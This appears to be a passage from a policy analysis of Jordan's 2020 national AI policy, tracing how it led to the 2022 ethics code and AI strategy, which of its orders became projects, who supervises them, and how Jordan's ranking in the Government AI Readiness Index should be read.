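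In its later AI strategy, the ministry listed the lack of a central body to monitor and regulate AI projects as a national weakness, and a dedicated regulator as an opportunity. Choosing a lead ministry in 2020 may still have been sensible, since a regulator can follow once there is more to regulate. But the savings from having one ministry in charge don't explain the lack of outside checks. Publishing the annual report would have cost almost nothing, and the prime minister could have chaired the committee without creating a new agency. In January 2025, the King gave the prime minister such a role in a later body, asking him to form and chair a council on future technology, as the Royal Hashemite Court's *King tasks PM with forming, chairing National Council for Future Technology* (2025) records.

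## How it led to the ethics code and the strategy, and what was carried out

### From paragraph 21 to the ethics code

The ethics code is the clearest example of something the policy ordered and led to. The ministry held workshops with the Jordan Open Source Association, a digital rights non-profit, and consulted the public on a draft in February 2022. The Cabinet approved the code on 3 August 2022, according to Digital Watch's *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics of Jordan*.

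*The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, published by the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship, cites paragraph 21 as a legal basis. Its Arabic text supports 20 December 2020 as the date of the policy's approval, but the English text gives 20 February 2020.

The code covers the policy's four topics: accountability, transparency, impartiality and privacy. It improves on the policy by making people, not AI systems, answer for any damage, and by extending impartiality to cover biased designers and data that reflect existing discrimination. The code would therefore apply to a recruitment program that learned from unfair past decisions.

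The ethics code added four more principles: humanity and society, reliability, integrity, and the environment. Reliability is probably the most useful, because the policy's list of risks left out the chance that a system gives a wrong answer. Developers should test a system against clear criteria before releasing it, and review it regularly afterwards. Under the integrity principle, they shouldn't exaggerate what the system can do. The code also has sections on research ethics and on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting in 2022. Users should be able to tell whether a person or a machine controls a character they meet there.

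The policy had asked the code's drafters to follow international practice. They drew on the AI ethics recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which its 193 member states, including Jordan, had adopted. They also based the code on "human and religious values, customs and traditions of the Jordanian society", which paragraph 21 doesn't mention. None of the code's eight principles is a specifically religious rule. The code also promotes diversity and democratic values, but it doesn't specify what to do if these conflict with custom.

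In the hospital example, the woman with appendicitis would be better off under the code than under the policy alone. Under the code, people shouldn't have to accept an AI system's decision without a right to human intervention. (The English translation mistakenly gives this right to the AI.) The hospital should also explain the decision and make it easy to complain, and the ministry should have its own channel for complaints.

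The ethics code has no penalties. In its introduction, Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship argues that ethics can influence people more than laws do, and without coercion. In December 2025, the ministry reported that it had sent the code to all institutions for them to follow. This makes the code more than a suggestion for public bodies, but it isn't evidence that institutions such as hospitals have changed how they work.

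### From paragraph 15 to the strategy

The ministry presented its draft AI strategy on 7 August 2022, four days after the Cabinet approved the code. The consultation notice, the Government of Jordan's *The ministry of digital economy Entrepreneurship presents the draft Jordanian strategy*, links the draft to the policy's demand for a general strategic framework (paragraph 15). Experts from the European Union, ESCWA and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) helped prepare the draft, according to The Jordan Times' *Digital Economy Ministry presents draft of national AI strategy* (2022).

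Prime Minister Khasawneh, whose Cabinet had approved the policy, helped launch the strategy on 17 November 2022 at a technology forum in Sweimeh, according to UNIDO's *Jordan presents its AI Strategy and Implementation Roadmap* (2022). The date the Cabinet approved the strategy is less certain. The October 2022 date in the ministry's brochure may be when ministers approved it, or only when officials finished it.

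The strategy has five objectives: skills, research, business and investment, a legal environment for safe use, and the use of AI in government and priority sectors. Digital infrastructure, one of the policy's five pillars, isn't a separate objective, though the strategy has a chapter on data. The ministry also set six numerical targets. Some cover start-ups, trainees and government projects, and the others are 30% more AI researchers and publications, better awareness of AI in 50 public bodies, and a 20% improvement in an international readiness index.

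The project cards from Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship list 68 planned projects, of which 41 apply AI in 12 sectors and only three concern law and ethics. Four projects are for water, which was on neither of the policy's lists of favoured sectors. The municipality of Amman is solely responsible for nine projects, some of which hardly need AI, such as charging points for electric cars and an app with walking and cycling routes.

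One card resembles the invented example of the hospital in Zarqa. The health ministry and the company Hakeem were to use AI to schedule emergency patients, starting in 2025. They would first study the models' accuracy, then try them at selected sites, and introduce them everywhere only if they proved effective. This order is sensible, but the measures of success were to be set only when the project started.

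Under another card, the education ministry would use AI to evaluate teachers based on their pupils' results. A teacher with a difficult class could get an unfair rating, and the card includes no safeguard against this. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry requires projects to check their data and comply with the ethics code, which might help if enforced.

### Which of the policy's orders became projects

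Many of the policy's orders reappear in the strategy with dates, but two of its safeguards don't.

| Order in the policy | Project in the strategy | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|
| Review of legislation (paragraph 19) | Study of relevant laws, with updates if needed | 2025-2026 |
| Ethics charter (21) | Publicity for the code, then a system to track compliance | 2023-2024, then 2025-2026 |
| Risk assessments by public bodies (22) | None | None |
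| Regulatory sandbox (23) | None | None |
| Higher standards for AI imports and exports (25) | Survey of this trade, then standards and instructions | 2024-2026 |
| New research centres (34) | Centres in universities and research institutions | 2026-2027 |
| Classification of AI entities (35-37) | Criteria, then publicity and incentives | 2024-2025, then 2026-2027 |
| Changes to school computing (42) | New material for grades 7 to 12 | 2023-2025 |

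The closest thing to the policy's sandbox is an innovation laboratory planned for 2026-2027. Entrepreneurs could use data in a trial environment there to develop products, whereas the sandbox was for evaluating systems that government bodies wanted to use. The ministry may have planned to set up the sandbox separately, or it may have dropped the idea.

The policy ordered a legal review in 2020, but the strategy schedules it for 2025-2026, after 31 of the 41 applied projects were due to start. A review can be more useful once there are real systems to examine, but five years is a long delay, and officials would have been building systems before they knew which laws needed changing.

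The strategy also drops the policy's regional plan for the research centres and moves responsibility for them from the digital economy ministry to the higher education ministry and the universities. This is probably more practical, because universities already have researchers and buildings.

### Who supervises the work

The policy had assigned the ethics code and the strategy to the AI committee, but the ministry took charge of both. Neither document mentions the committee.

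The committee may still have met. Jordan had told WIPO in early 2020 that a national AI committee existed, and a ministerial committee can meet without publishing anything. In the strategy, the ministry complained that there was no central government body to supervise AI research and development projects. This is also weak evidence that the committee never met, because the ministry could have made that complaint even with an active committee.

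In the strategy, Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship set up a different arrangement:

- The National Council for Entrepreneurship, which the Cabinet had formed in January 2022, follows the strategy's progress and reports to the Cabinet.
- A steering committee from government, companies and universities gives advice.
- A dedicated unit in the ministry supervises the projects, reports to the council and deals with donors.

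The chart of these bodies has a stray Japanese label for a working group of officials and academics, so Japanese advisers probably helped design it.

The new unit restores something the ministry cut from the earlier draft, and the ministry now has to report to a council instead of a committee that its own minister chairs. The strategy doesn't specify who sits on the council, so it is unclear how much more independent this arrangement is. An entrepreneurship council is also an odd choice to oversee an ethics code, since its main interest is presumably in new businesses.

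The prime minister also has a council on future technology. By December 2025, the ministry was describing its digital government work as in line with that council's outcomes, in a statement that Ammon News carried in *Jordan ranks 4th in Arab world in GovTech Maturity Index 2025*. It is unclear how the two councils divide responsibility for AI.

### What the ministry has done

The best-documented work is an assessment of how ready public bodies were for AI, which the ministry carried out with the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA). The plan was to examine the equipment, data, procedures and staff of about 20 institutions, then give each one an AI strategy. In the slides from December 2025, the ministry listed 18 institutions, including the ministries of health, education, finance and the interior.

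The ministry also reported more than 45 workshops, more than 3,000 trained employees and a 26% rise in awareness of AI. The strategy called for training 3,000 civil servants a year to reach 15,000 in 2027. If 3,000 is the total so far, training is well behind schedule, but the figure may cover only the employees who took part in the assessment. The slides also mention more than 400 "transformational projects". These are probably proposals from the assessment, since 400 working systems would be far more than the strategy planned.

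There is also some evidence of actual systems. On its AI web page, Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship reports that the tax department has adopted AI techniques, and it shares news of projects in agriculture and electricity. All three match areas in the strategy. The ministry also describes a project, dated November 2022 to January 2026, to put four uses of AI into practice in priority sectors. Four would be few compared with the target of 25 government projects, though other bodies may have completed more.

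Siraj, a learning platform based on the Jordanian school curriculum, is the system with the largest reported use. It had more than 191,000 users by December 2025. The ministry credits it to the future technology council, and it didn't come from the strategy's project cards. The number of users doesn't measure whether pupils learn more with the platform.

Universities may also have introduced AI degrees earlier than planned. The strategy scheduled new AI degrees for 2025-2026, but by the end of 2025 seven more universities offered AI degrees than in 2022.

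Parliament later passed the personal data protection law that the policy had deferred to. Law No. 24 of 2023 took effect in March 2024, more than three years after the policy. It filled the biggest legal gap the ministry had named in 2020, but it doesn't settle every question about AI.

Other measures are plans or announcements so far. The ministry has described a "twinning" project with the European Union, in which European experts would help it with AI and data protection. A civil service official has presented a framework of AI skills for public employees, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Jordan Targets Regional AI Leadership With New Public Sector AI Framework*. Neither description is enough to judge the results.

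The slides and the web page don't mention a sandbox, a grading of AI companies or annual reports on the policy. Both are short publicity documents, so they may simply have left these out. But the ministry had good reason to advertise a working sandbox or the first graded companies, so the omission makes it a little less likely that the sandbox or the grading had got far.

It is also unclear whether the four-year review, probably due by the end of 2024, took place. In December 2025, the ministry's slides still listed the 2020 policy first among its AI documents, with no newer version. Officials may have reviewed the policy and kept it, or treated the strategy as the update. The debate has since moved to the strategy, which the experts quoted by Jordan News in 2026 wanted the government to revise.

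### What the readiness index measures

The ministry presents Jordan's rise in the Government AI Readiness Index as a result of its work. The British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes this index, which scores governments on how ready they are to use AI in public services. The slides give Jordan's rank in four editions:

| Edition | Rank | Countries in the index | Rank as a share of countries |
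|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80th | 160 | 50% |
| 2022 | 63rd | 181 | 35% |
| 2023 | 55th | 193 | 28% |
| 2024 | 49th | 188 | 26% |

Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2022) explains that the number of countries in the index changed, but Jordan improved on either measure. The largest improvement came in 2022, the year of the code and the strategy. UNIDO's *Jordan improves its position in Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2023) says the index has 39 indicators in three groups, covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Jordan's score for government rose from 38.26 to 67.54 that year, which UNIDO attributes to the strategy.

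But the strategy's five-year plan hadn't started yet. The index gives credit for having a national AI strategy, so a government can gain many points by publishing one before it has built anything. That is reasonable for an index of readiness, because a plan helps a government prepare, but the index doesn't measure whether hospitals or schools are using AI well.

The strategy's target of a 20% improvement in the index could refer to Jordan's rank or its score. If it refers to the rank, and the starting point is the 80th place quoted in the strategy, Jordan needed to reach 64th. It already ranked 63rd in the 2022 edition, before the plan's first year. If the target refers to the score, which was 44.38 in 2021, Jordan needed about 53.3.

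Later editions contain more evidence of what was put into practice. According to the ministry's *International Indicators Of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 report highlighted Jordan's project to forecast electricity loads with AI. This project is part of the strategy. Better forecasts could help operators decide which power stations to run.

Oxford Insights changed its categories for 2025, so ranks from that edition aren't directly comparable with Jordan's 49th place in 2024. The six categories now include policy capacity and public sector adoption. Scoring these separately is useful because a country can do much better on one than the other. Lebanon scored 42 for policy capacity but less than 19 for adoption, according to results published by the bank Credit Libanais. Jordan's scores in these two categories would be much more informative than its overall rank.

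Jordan also came 49th in a different ranking, the 2026 responsible AI index, but its results there reflect less well on the ethics code. Jordan News reports that, four years after the Cabinet approved the code, Jordan came 61st of 135 for trust and safety and 74th for ethics and sustainability, where it scored only 30.82 points.
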